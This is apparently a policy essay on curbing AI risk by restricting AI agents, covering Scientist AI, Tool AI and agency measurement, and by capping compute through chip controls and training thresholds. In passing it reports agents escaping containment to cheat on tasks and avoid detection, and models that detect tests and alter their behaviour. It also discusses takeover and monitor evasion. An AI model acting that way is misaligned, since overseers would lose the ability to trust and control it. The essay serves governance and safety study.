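| Gradual disempowerment | 4 points | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **20 points** | **14** | **6** |

If A is the risk that depends on agents, N is the rest and c is the share of A that the limit removes, the remaining risk is

N + (1 − c) × A

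A perfect limit (c = 1) would reduce the risk from 20 points to 6, and one that removed half of A would reduce it to 13. The true remainder would be slightly higher, because a world that avoids an AI takeover can still suffer another kind of catastrophe. In this example, 86 of every hundred worlds avoid an agent-driven catastrophe, and 6 of those 86 (about 7 per cent) suffer another kind. If the same proportion holds for the 14 worlds in which a perfect limit prevents a takeover, it adds back about one point.

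The result depends heavily on how likely takeover is compared with the other routes. Someone could reach the same total of 20 points by assigning 4 to takeover, 6 each to weapons and concentration of power, and 4 to gradual disempowerment. If the share of each route that depends on agents stayed the same, a perfect limit on agents would remove only 10 of those points.

Proposals to ban agents, or to replace them with non-agentic systems such as the "Scientist AI", aim to reduce A. They could also increase N if companies redirected money from agents to making other systems more capable. If N rose by half in the first example, a perfect limit on agents would leave at least 9 points of risk. Preventing that rise would require some control over how capable the remaining systems become and who may use them.

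## Restricting AI agents while allowing other AI

If most of the danger comes from AI agents, a government could ban those and let companies keep improving systems that translate, predict or answer questions. Doctors would still get better diagnostic tools and AI companies would still have something to sell, so the ban should meet less resistance than a halt to all AI. Its main weakness is that developers can turn many non-agentic systems into agents, so improving those systems during the ban could make later agents more capable.

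### Barring one combination of properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants governments to bar systems that match or exceed the best humans in all three. He would allow systems that are strong in only one of these properties as "Tool AI". Examples include an auction-bidding program, which is autonomous, a small language model, which is general, and AlphaGo, which excels at one game. Systems that combine two of the properties would also stay legal but would need much more careful management.

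Governments would enforce the line partly by capping the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI. They would also impose strict liability on anyone who built a system with all three properties, so that the developer would pay for any harm even if it had taken every precaution. Developers of weaker or narrower systems would be exempt, which gives companies a reason to stay well clear of the line even if its exact position is uncertain. But the threat of a lawsuit is a poor deterrent against a catastrophe that the courts would not survive, so the caps matter more.

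A tool could keep some autonomy if its makers guaranteed limits on what it could do. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, defines a guarantee as a probability of failure together with a reason to believe the number. A developer might have to show, for instance, that an off-switch would fail less than once in a million attempts. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, which engineers can so far produce only for short programs and simple properties. Aguirre hoped that AI would extend such proofs to larger programs, which looks more plausible now that AI can produce computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures. Somebody still has to state the property precisely, which is difficult even for one that sounds simple, such as "a human can always shut it down."

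Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI, but thinks people would lose surprisingly little by waiting. The harder problem is that he thought society could probably manage Tool AI as long as it stayed about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025, and the best systems are now much more powerful. A government that adopted the plan today would have to force companies back to weaker models or accept tools more powerful than those Aguirre had in mind.

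### Many services instead of one agent

In a 2019 report, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, described a way for AI to be very capable without being an agent, which he called "comprehensive AI services". AI would consist of many services, each of which performs a bounded task and stops. A company that wanted a better battery might use one service to search the literature, another to propose materials and a third to simulate them, while its engineers decided what to build. Some services would design new services, so AI could speed up AI research without any single system having long-term goals.

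Industry instead built general models, because training one turned out to be cheaper than training thousands of specialised ones. But each answer from a general model is still a bounded task, so Drexler's scheme could apply as a rule about how people use such models. However, services can combine to form an agent, as Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive showed, and Drexler offered no clear test for when that has happened.

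### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a more specific design called Scientist AI. They argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, affordances (the actions available to it) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). Scientist AI would have great intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities.

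The design has two parts. A world model generates theories about what caused the data it examines, giving more weight to theories that are short and fit the data well. A second part, which Bengio and colleagues call the inference machine, averages over these theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is right.

Suppose several hospital patients develop the same rash. The world model gives a 60 per cent probability to a contaminated lotion, 30 per cent to a virus and 10 per cent to something else. A doctor asks whether new cases will appear if the hospital throws the lotion away. If the chance of new cases is 5 per cent under the first theory, 80 per cent under the second and 50 per cent under the third, the answer is

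0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 32 per cent

A system that relied only on the lotion theory would have estimated 5 per cent. Considering several theories protects against such overconfidence, which matters a great deal if people use the system to decide whether an action is safe.

### How the design avoids goals

Today's language models begin by imitating human writing. Because people write in pursuit of goals, the models may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Scientist AI's developers would instead record most sentences in its training text as facts about who said what, for example that a newspaper called a bridge safe on 3 May. The system would then have to estimate from all the evidence whether the bridge is safe. It would learn to explain what people write instead of imitating it.

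As a second safeguard, LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build Scientist AI, would train the system only on a fixed set of data and never adjust it according to what happened after people used its answers. LawZero calls this consequence-invariance. An AI whose training rewarded it whenever its forecasts came true would have an incentive to bring about what it predicted. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the prediction come true.

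Other features leave little room for hidden aims. Each question should have one correct probability, so the system can't choose among equally good answers to serve a hidden aim. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. Users can also ask what would happen in a hypothetical world where nobody saw the answer, which rules out self-fulfilling forecasts. Finally, a theory of the world that includes a secret agenda would be longer than one without it, and the rule that favours short theories makes a theory with ten extra bits of description 1,024 times less probable before the system looks at any data.

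Finally, the system checks whether its own answers could cause harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would. It then estimates a 30 per cent chance that revealing this number would lead to harm, so the software around it withholds the answer.

### Results so far

The main result since 2025 is theoretical. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

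chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If the predictors that training could start from are grouped by similar training error, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply such a share. With invented numbers, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

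Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because a great harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way. They argue that C should be small because nothing in the training favours harmful outcomes. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody has measured either number in a real system. Bengio and colleagues also specify what converting ordinary text into "who said what" must achieve, but they don't give a finished method for doing it. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

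Some critics think the design distinguishes too sharply between predicting agents and being an agent. A system that can predict what a skilled liar will do has learned how to lie well, and might use that knowledge in its own answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that consistent lying would make the predictor less accurate, so training would discourage it. They admit that a predictor might still hold beliefs it can't put into words. Only experiments on a working system could settle much of this.

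No such system exists yet. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July 2026 and that its immediate goal was a tool that monitors other companies' models. That month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027.

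LawZero has also published an experiment that tested ordinary language models, not Scientist AI. The models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity and locate the sentence where it happened. This is relevant to whether a model can detect that it is in training.

### What a rule would have to measure

A legislature can't just require everyone to build Scientist AI, because a law must also classify systems that companies designed in other ways. Peter McCluskey, who writes about AI risk, considered this problem after Bengio suggested restricting agents. McCluskey would prefer such restrictions to other ways of slowing AI if somebody could turn them into a clear guideline, but he found that nobody had.

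In McCluskey's view, a rule against "agentiness" would have to measure the scope of a system's goals, meaning how far into the future they reach and how much of the world they concern. A translation program with a narrow goal translates the text it is given well and does nothing to improve its later translations. This narrow scope was easy to see in simple AI systems, because they stopped learning before anyone used them and each use ended with an output. Memory makes scope harder to judge, because even a chatbot has to keep track of what it has already written, and anything it carries forward could support a longer-term goal.

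A system's risk can't be judged only by how far ahead it plans. McCluskey doesn't want a program that forecasts bond prices ten years ahead to count as riskier than one that maximises a company's profits this quarter. The forecaster predicts prices without trying to influence them, while the profit-maximiser might do almost anything within three months to raise profits.

Researchers have suggested more technical tests. One would penalise an AI for changing its own ability to achieve other goals, which should discourage it from gathering power. McCluskey thinks this could work for a developer who sincerely wanted it to, but that regulators trying to measure it would end up guessing. Another test, from Google DeepMind, checks whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. It seems to need expensive experiments on a finished system, but a regulator would like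 to decide before training starts.

McCluskey suggested having a powerful AI inspect each new system's code and answer a fixed set of questions about its goals. He gave this a 25 per cent chance of becoming useful in time. AI has since become much better at reading code, but the code that trains a neural network doesn't reveal what goals the network will learn. Testing the finished network has also become less informative, since some models can now detect a test and change their behaviour.

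Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring agency inside the model instead. They score it on three scales:

- preference rigidity: how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks
- independent operation: how far it can proceed without asking a person
- goal persistence: how well it keeps pursuing a goal after setbacks

Boddy and Joseph's method builds on an experiment in which other researchers found patterns in a chatbot's internal activity that corresponded to the user's age, gender, education and social status. Strengthening or weakening a pattern could change how the chatbot represented the user. Boddy and Joseph expect to find similar patterns for their three scales and turn them into "agency sliders". A regulator could then set a lower limit for AI in a power station than for a research assistant, with an absolute ceiling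 for all systems. Insurers could charge more for systems with higher scores.

Nobody has yet shown that the sliders work. Even if they do, they measure only the model, and some of an agent's persistence can come from the software around it. A model with a low persistence score would keep going if a simple program restarted it after every failure and gave it the goal again. Anyone with a copy of the model could also turn the sliders back up. A ceiling would therefore need to cover the whole product, and it would work better for models that stay on their developers' computers than for models that anyone can download.

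### How a predictor becomes an agent

Suppose a language model can only continue a piece of text. A small company wants it to find customers, and adds the following:

1. **Tools.** A short program reads the model's output and carries out any commands in it, such as searching the web or sending an email.
2. **Memory.** The program saves what the model has done and learned, and includes it in the next request.
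3. **A loop.** After each action, the program shows the model the result and asks what a good salesperson would do next. It repeats this until the goal is met or the money runs out.
4. **Reinforcement learning on long tasks.** The developer lets the model attempt thousands of long jobs and adjusts it to make the successful behaviour more likely.

The first three additions need only ordinary software and would also work on Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, act on its answers and report back the results. This could create an agent even if the user didn't intend to.

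A plain predictor run in a loop makes a poor agent, however, because small errors accumulate. If a job takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish only 37 per cent of such jobs (0.99<sup>100</sup>), while one that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will finish 90 per cent. Reinforcement learning can provide much of this extra reliability, partly by teaching the model to detect and correct its mistakes.

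Much of the danger from AI may come from agents. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) discusses a series of incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. He traces this behaviour to imitation of human writing followed by several kinds of reinforcement learning, including "agentic training", in which a model practises acting in the outside world. He argues that the model keeps behaving after training as if the rewards were still coming.

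Agentic training is therefore the most promising step to regulate. Anybody can write a loop, but large-scale reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power and skilled staff, and few companies do it at the frontier. Inspectors could examine which tasks a company trains its models on. Training on mathematics or programming problems would be hard to classify, because it improves a model's reasoning and also gives it practice at working through many steps towards a goal.

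### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on technology, argued in 2016 that people who could build AI tools, which only give advice, would end up building agents, which act by themselves, partly for economic reasons. A tool can work only as fast as the person acting on its advice. If a job involves 500 actions and a person needs a minute to approve each, approval alone takes more than eight hours. A rival using an agent could finish hours earlier. In some businesses, such as high-speed trading, waiting for a person would make the product useless.

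The second reason is that agents learn better. Choosing what to read, which experiment to run, when to consult a database and how long to think about a problem are all actions. An AI that learns to choose them well will become more intelligent as well as more useful. A company that built tools for prediction but refused to build agents would fall behind even at prediction.

Events have mostly supported Gwern's argument. Companies now sell agents and use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which are improving quickly. Bengio and colleagues also expect competition between companies and countries to favor more autonomous AI.

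The Scientist AI proposal offers a partial answer to Gwern's second point. The system could calculate which experiment would most reduce its uncertainty about competing theories, and people could then carry it out. It would direct its own learning to some extent without acting in the world. This could work well in medicine or chemistry, where experiments are slow anyway and a person's approval adds little delay, but it would be a severe handicap in software, where an agent can run thousands of experiments in a day.

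Gwern's argument is strongest against voluntary restraint. Companies would also earn more if they could ignore fishing quotas or dump waste in rivers, but laws stop many of them. Because of commercial pressure, a ban on agents would need inspections and penalties, and companies would keep testing its limits.

### What a ban would now have to undo

In early 2025, a ban on AI agents would mainly have prevented future development and use. Aguirre noted at the time that autonomy lagged behind other AI abilities and that companies were only beginning to focus on it. By late 2026, the leading companies routinely used agents for research and programming. Agents have also spread far enough outside the laboratories to worry insurers, some of whom have refused to cover losses from AI, as Patriquin reports.

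A full ban on AI agents would take working products away from paying customers, who would lobby against it along with the companies. Models would also keep what they learned from agentic training after companies switched off the loop that lets them act as agents. Regulators would therefore have to make companies replace those models or trust the companies not to switch the loop back on. Nobody can recall models that developers have already released for anyone to download.

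The law would also need exceptions. Driverless cars are agents, but few people want to ban them for fear of an AI takeover. Bengio and colleagues accept that a narrow agent may be safe enough if its knowledge and actions are limited to one field.

A freeze on training more capable agents would be much easier to impose than a ban on all agents. Existing agents could stay in use, so customers would lose nothing they already had, and only a few developers would have to change their plans. A government could therefore act sooner. The drawback is that existing agents already help to build more capable ones.

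### How much delay a ban would leave

A ban on agents slows AI less than its length suggests, because non-agentic AI keeps improving in the meantime. Let D be the length of the ban in years, f the pace of non-agentic progress as a share of the normal pace, and c the time it takes to convert a model into an agent afterwards. By the end of the ban, developers have made f × D years' worth of progress. The delay is therefore

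delay = (1 − f) × D + c

Suppose, for illustration, that a ban on AI agents lasts three years, non-agentic AI improves at 70 per cent of the normal pace, and converting it into agents takes three months. The delay is then 0.3 × 3 + 0.25 = 1.15 years. Other assumptions about pace and conversion time give very different delays for the same ban.

| Pace of non-agentic progress | Delay if conversion takes 3 months | Delay if conversion takes 1 year |
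|---|---|---|
| 40% of normal | 2.05 years | 2.8 years |
| 70% | 1.15 years | 1.9 years |
| 90% | 0.55 years | 1.3 years |
| 100% | 0.25 years | 1 year |
| 110% | none (about 3 weeks sooner) | 0.7 years |

The outcome in the last row could happen if companies moved the money they now spend on agents into building larger general models, and those models turned out to be the harder part of AGI.

Epoch AI's growth rates, 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, give a rough guess at f for a very strict ban. If a ban ruled out all reinforcement learning, progress might fall to 6/14, or about 43 per cent, of its present pace, and the delay would be nearly two years. But companies have had little reason to improve non-reasoning models since 2024, so f would probably be higher if they invested more in them. A ban that covered only agentic training would also slow progress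 less.

Converting other AI systems into agents could also be quick. Developers already know how to build agents, and nothing would stop them from writing the software during the ban. They would then only need to do the reinforcement learning, which might take months.

The formula assumes that AGI is far enough away for the ban to end first, which with these numbers means at least 2.1 years of normal progress. If AGI were only one year away, non-agentic AI would reach the necessary level after about 17 months of the ban (1/0.7 years), and then only the law would prevent developers from turning it into a dangerous agent. If everyone obeyed, that agent would arrive three months after the ban ended, or 2.25 years late. A developer who cheated could have it after about 20 months, only 8 months late. A ban on agents therefore depends more and more on perfect compliance as the permitted systems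 improve. Limits on computing power would ease this problem by slowing the permitted systems too.

### Non-agentic AI as a substitute and a monitor

Supporters of Scientist AI can reply that a simple count of months leaves out its main benefits. If people could get most of what they want from AI without agents, fewer of them would pay for agents or object to a ban. Bengio and colleagues hope that this would also make it easier for countries to agree on common rules. A ban with less opposition should last longer. If good substitutes extended a ban from three years to six but raised the pace of non-agentic progress from 70 to 80 per cent, the delay would grow from 1.15 years to 1.45.

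Non-agentic AI would substitute best for agents in science and medicine, where people mainly want answers. It would work least well for people who want to hand off a task entirely, such as handling invoices. Since saving labour is one of the main reasons companies buy AI, non-agentic AI will probably reduce the demand for agents only modestly.

A stronger argument for restricting only agents is that other AI could help with safety research. Researchers could ask an honest predictor where a proposed safety method was likely to fail, without worrying that goals of its own had shaped the answer. Predictors would improve each year during a three-year ban on agents, so researchers might make more progress than they would during an equally long pause on all AI development.

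A predictor could also monitor the agents that people build anyway. *AI Safety* (2026) describes, for example, an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates what the patch would do, and separate checks and operational controls guard against the predictor's errors. This does not require a ban on agents, and LawZero could offer a first version within a year or so by adapting existing language models. That version would lack the protections of the full design, because the adapted models would already have learned by imitating people.

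Bengio and colleagues say that a monitor must be at least as capable as the agent it oversees, or the agent may find a way around it. So LawZero would have to keep up with much richer companies or get them to adopt its methods.

The other difficulty is that good monitoring could speed up the spread of agents. Patriquin reports that distrust of AI has kept companies from fully adopting it, and cites a study in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, predicts that investment in AI trust and security will encourage adoption. Each agent might then be safer, but there would be more of them, and their makers would have more money to build the next generation. A government that wants both safety and delay would have to both require monitoring and limit agentic training.

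## Limiting computing power

Unlike a ban on AI agents, a limit on computing power would slow every kind of advanced AI, because the same chips train and run all of it. Chips are also easier to control than code or ideas. Anyone can copy a program in seconds, but a leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, comes from one of a few factories and can be in only one place at a time.

### From lithography machine to data centre

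Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the leading ones, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory that goes into each chip. The finished chips go into servers in data centres, where many customers rent them by the hour.

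A government could apply a limit at any of these stages.

| Stage | Who controls it | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Export licences, and a record of where each machine goes |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Restrictions on sales to unapproved chipmakers |
| Chip production | TSMC | Yearly quotas, with inspectors in the factories |
| Sale and shipping | Chip designers, server makers, dealers | Export licences, and a register of each chip's owner and location |
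| Data centres | AI and cloud companies | Limits on the size of clusters and training runs |
| Rented computing | Cloud companies | Identity checks on large customers |

Shortages at one stage have already held back the whole chain. Packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. By the end of 2025 memory had probably taken its place.

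Limits near the start of the chip supply chain affect every buyer and need few inspectors, but they take effect slowly because they don't cover chips people already own. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million chips by late 2025, and developers typically keep training frontier models on a leading chip for almost four years after its release.

Limits on data centres work sooner. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large sites, according to *The Closing Window* (2026) by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to dangerous AI development. One AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs at least 100 megawatts and could be found through satellite images or grid records.

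### A pause button for large training runs

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes how governments could build a "Compute Pause Button" to pause training that crosses a threshold. Its example thresholds, taken from existing regulatory proposals, are 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a training run and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for a cluster of chips.

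The two figures cover different cases, since a rule based only on cluster size would miss a developer who used fewer chips for longer. An Nvidia H100, the leading chip of 2022, performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so the cluster limit corresponds to 100,000 of them. If training runs at 40 per cent of that speed, the full cluster would complete 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about three days, while 1,000 chips would take more than nine months.

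Al Ramiah and colleagues would base the trigger on compute rather than on tests of dangerous abilities, because a test can't reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for. Tests would still help keep the threshold up to date. When a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute, an expert panel would lower the threshold. The European Commission can already revise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full vote of Parliament.

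The scheme has three stages, which Al Ramiah and colleagues compare to taxation. Governance sets the rules, like a tax code. Enforcement prevents or punishes violations, as when employers withhold tax from wages. Verification checks afterwards whether people obeyed, like an audit.

Offline licensing is one way to limit computing power. A regulator grants each chip a budget of operations, and software built into the chip counts them. When the budget runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner obtains a new licence. The regulator can start a pause by refusing to renew licences for large clusters. The scheme works even for chips with no internet connection, although a skilled owner might forge a licence or tamper with the counter.

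The controls that governments could introduce soonest are also the easiest to defeat. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that offline licensing through a software update and limits on the connections between chips would both be ready within a year. Sealed processors that record every calculation and resist tampering would need several years of research. Software might be enough for a government restraining its own companies, which it can also inspect and fine. Rival countries that expect each other to cheat would want the sealed processors, which on the shortest forecasts would arrive after AGI.

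The example threshold is also out of date. The largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A cap at 10<sup>25</sup> would leave the largest existing models in use but forbid anyone from training another that large.

### Caps on runs, on chips and on growth

A cap on the size of training runs is the narrowest kind of limit. Under a cap of 10<sup>25</sup> operations per model, a company with 100,000 H100s could still do more than 120 runs of that size in a year. It could use those runs to search for better methods, or use the chips to run its existing models.

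A cap on chip production would slow experiments and the everyday use of AI as well. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare it to the quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets each year for controlled drugs. The computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that pace, total capacity grows 16-fold in three years. If governments froze production at its present rate, total capacity would still grow about 3.5-fold over the same period.

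Governments could also limit growth directly. In 2023 Cleo Nardo proposed *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, where an OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. The largest permitted training run would grow by a factor of 10<sup>0.2</sup>, or 1.58, each year until 2050:

limit in year t = 10<sup>24 + 0.2 × (t − 2022)</sup> operations

A hundredfold rise would take ten years under this limit, compared with just under three years at the recent growth rate of fivefold a year. Nardo offered the limit as a shared goal, like the 2°C target for global warming, and left the choice of policies to others.

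Nardo tied the limit to the start of 2022 so that nobody could get a looser limit by dragging out negotiations. GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, had therefore exceeded the limit before the proposal appeared and would not have been allowed until March 2029. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to wait until 2032. One reader objected that a limit below what OpenAI had already built would make everyone else accept second-class status for years.

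A version that started from 10<sup>26</sup> at the end of 2026 would be easier to agree on. It would permit 10<sup>28</sup> at the end of 2036, which companies would otherwise reach in late 2029.

Nardo's limit would double every 18 months, slightly faster than the two-year doubling in Moore's law, the usual rule of thumb for progress in chips. Another reader urged a rate like this, because a slower one would leave a growing gap between the computing power available and the amount allowed.

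### How better methods erode a cap

Developers learn to get more out of the same compute, so a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years developers can build models under the cap that would have needed g<sup>t</sup> times as much compute at the start. If g is 3, five years of progress has the same effect as raising the cap 3<sup>5</sup> = 243-fold.

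The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 study of language models, and most newer estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho guesses that the gain is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between twofold and 50-fold. At tenfold a year, a cap would become 100,000 times looser in five years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | How much a fixed cap loosens in five years | Time until it has loosened 100-fold |
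|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 32-fold | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 243-fold | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 100,000-fold | 2 years |
| 50-fold | about 310 million-fold | 1.2 years |

Other estimates are both higher and lower than Ho's. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a weighted average gain of 60-fold a year and a median of 16-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools several measurements, including one in which the necessary compute halves every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7-fold a year.

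The data behind all these figures are poor. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so researchers often have only a handful of models to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds gains of anywhere from twofold to 400-fold a year. Ho mentions an absurd case in which GPT-5 matched a rival's model that was a month older, using a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, the gain over a year would be 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million-fold.

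A better reason to doubt that a cap would erode so quickly is that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so part of the measured gain comes from the growth in compute that a cap would stop. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain to the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. At a tiny scale of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, a decade of progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for language models generally.

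*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* discusses a breakdown in which efficiency gains that did not depend on scale came to 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, a cap on computing power would loosen only about 1.5-fold in five years. But the experiments behind this result were far smaller than real training runs and did not measure the benefits of better data or of training after the initial stage. Ho thinks better data explain much of recent progress.

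Companies could also use the large models they already have to teach smaller ones that fit under the cap. In an early demonstration of this technique, called distillation, a small language model kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance and took 3 per cent of the compute to train. Distillation is less useful for making a small model better than its teacher, so under a cap this source of progress would probably run out once small models had caught up with the best existing ones.

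A fixed cap would therefore probably loosen by less than tenfold a year, but regulators would still have to keep lowering it. If the gain did continue at tenfold a year, they would have to cut a cap of 10<sup>25</sup> operations to 10<sup>20</sup> within five years to hold capability constant. One H100 could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations in about three days, and no inspector could find everyone who owns a single chip. Peter Barnett expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months will also need some restrictions on research.

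The same problem affects limits on growth. Nardo's definition of a training run's size adjusts for major advances in method, so if an advance cuts the necessary compute to a third, each run that uses it is counted at three times its actual compute. If efficiency tripled every year, the permitted amount of actual compute would have to fall by almost half each year (1.58 / 3 = 0.53, where 1.58 is the permitted yearly growth factor for adjusted size). If efficiency rose tenfold every year, permitted compute would have to fall by 84 per cent a year.

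If the limit instead counted only actual operations, and efficiency kept rising tenfold a year, compute and efficiency together would grow about 16-fold a year rather than 50-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 71 per cent of the usual pace, so the limit would slow progress by less than a third.

Limiting compute would slow progress much more if developing better methods also depends on compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and test. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this dependence and concludes that if compute grew half as fast, the length of tasks AI can complete would also grow half as fast. In that model, if compute grew 1.58-fold a year instead of fivefold, progress would fall to about 29 per cent of its present pace. The length of tasks AI can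 complete, which now doubles every 3.6 months, would take about a year to double. To have this effect, the limit would have to cover the compute that companies use for experiments, not just individual training runs.

### Compute used after the initial training

When lawmakers first wrote compute thresholds, developers put most of their compute into teaching a model to predict text. They now also use large amounts for reinforcement learning, and still more when a finished model reasons at length before answering. Ho observed in February 2026 that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A cap on the initial training alone would have missed most of that improvement.

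A regulator can easily include reinforcement learning by adding its operations to the model's total, as Nardo's definition does. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, the compute used for reinforcement learning grew tenfold every few months in the first year of reasoning models. Epoch AI expected growth to slow to about fourfold a year once reinforcement learning made up a large share of all training compute.

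Reasoning during use is harder to limit, because it happens every time someone asks a question. A cap on total chips would restrict it, but less than expected, because the same amount of computing power can run more AI agents over time. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI. Peter Barnett thinks regulators may eventually have to monitor how people use models as well as how companies train them. If dangerous amounts of reasoning need a large cluster, inspectors would already be monitoring the site.

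Finished models are harder to control. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The leading downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that a company has deleted every copy of a model. A compute cap is therefore much more useful before a dangerous model exists than afterwards.

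### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also get around a limit on cluster size by dividing one training run among many small clusters. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange huge amounts of data. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research that cut the necessary connection speed about 100-fold with little loss of performance. They conclude that limits on connections between chips may soon stop working. Peter Barnett notes that companies and smaller groups were still publishing better methods in 2026.

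*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which inspectors would ignore any cluster of up to 16 H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed, and with no losses from slow connections, 50 such clusters could complete 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year. At 2025 prices of about $500,000 per cluster, the chips would cost roughly $25 million. A law-abiding company would not try this, but a government or a rich criminal group could afford it.

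Regulators could respond by limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters or lowering their permitted size. Internet providers could watch for the steady traffic produced by a training run shared across clusters, although a careful developer might disguise it. These measures would make cheating slower and riskier, but each would also bring more harmless users under inspection.

### Export controls and smuggling

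The best evidence on how well chip controls work comes from American efforts to keep advanced chips out of China. The United States began broadly restricting AI chip sales to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and partly relaxed them later that year.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. Trade records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports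 to China.

Even a small part of this would matter under a global cap. One per cent of the median estimate is 6,600 chips, which could complete 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about six weeks if gathered in one place.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 but went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, according to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). The sellers needed no licence because on paper Megaspeed was not a Chinese company. Nvidia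 says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia had put it on an internal "do not sell" list. A register that tracked each chip from owner to owner might have exposed these transfers, whereas a licence covers only a single sale.

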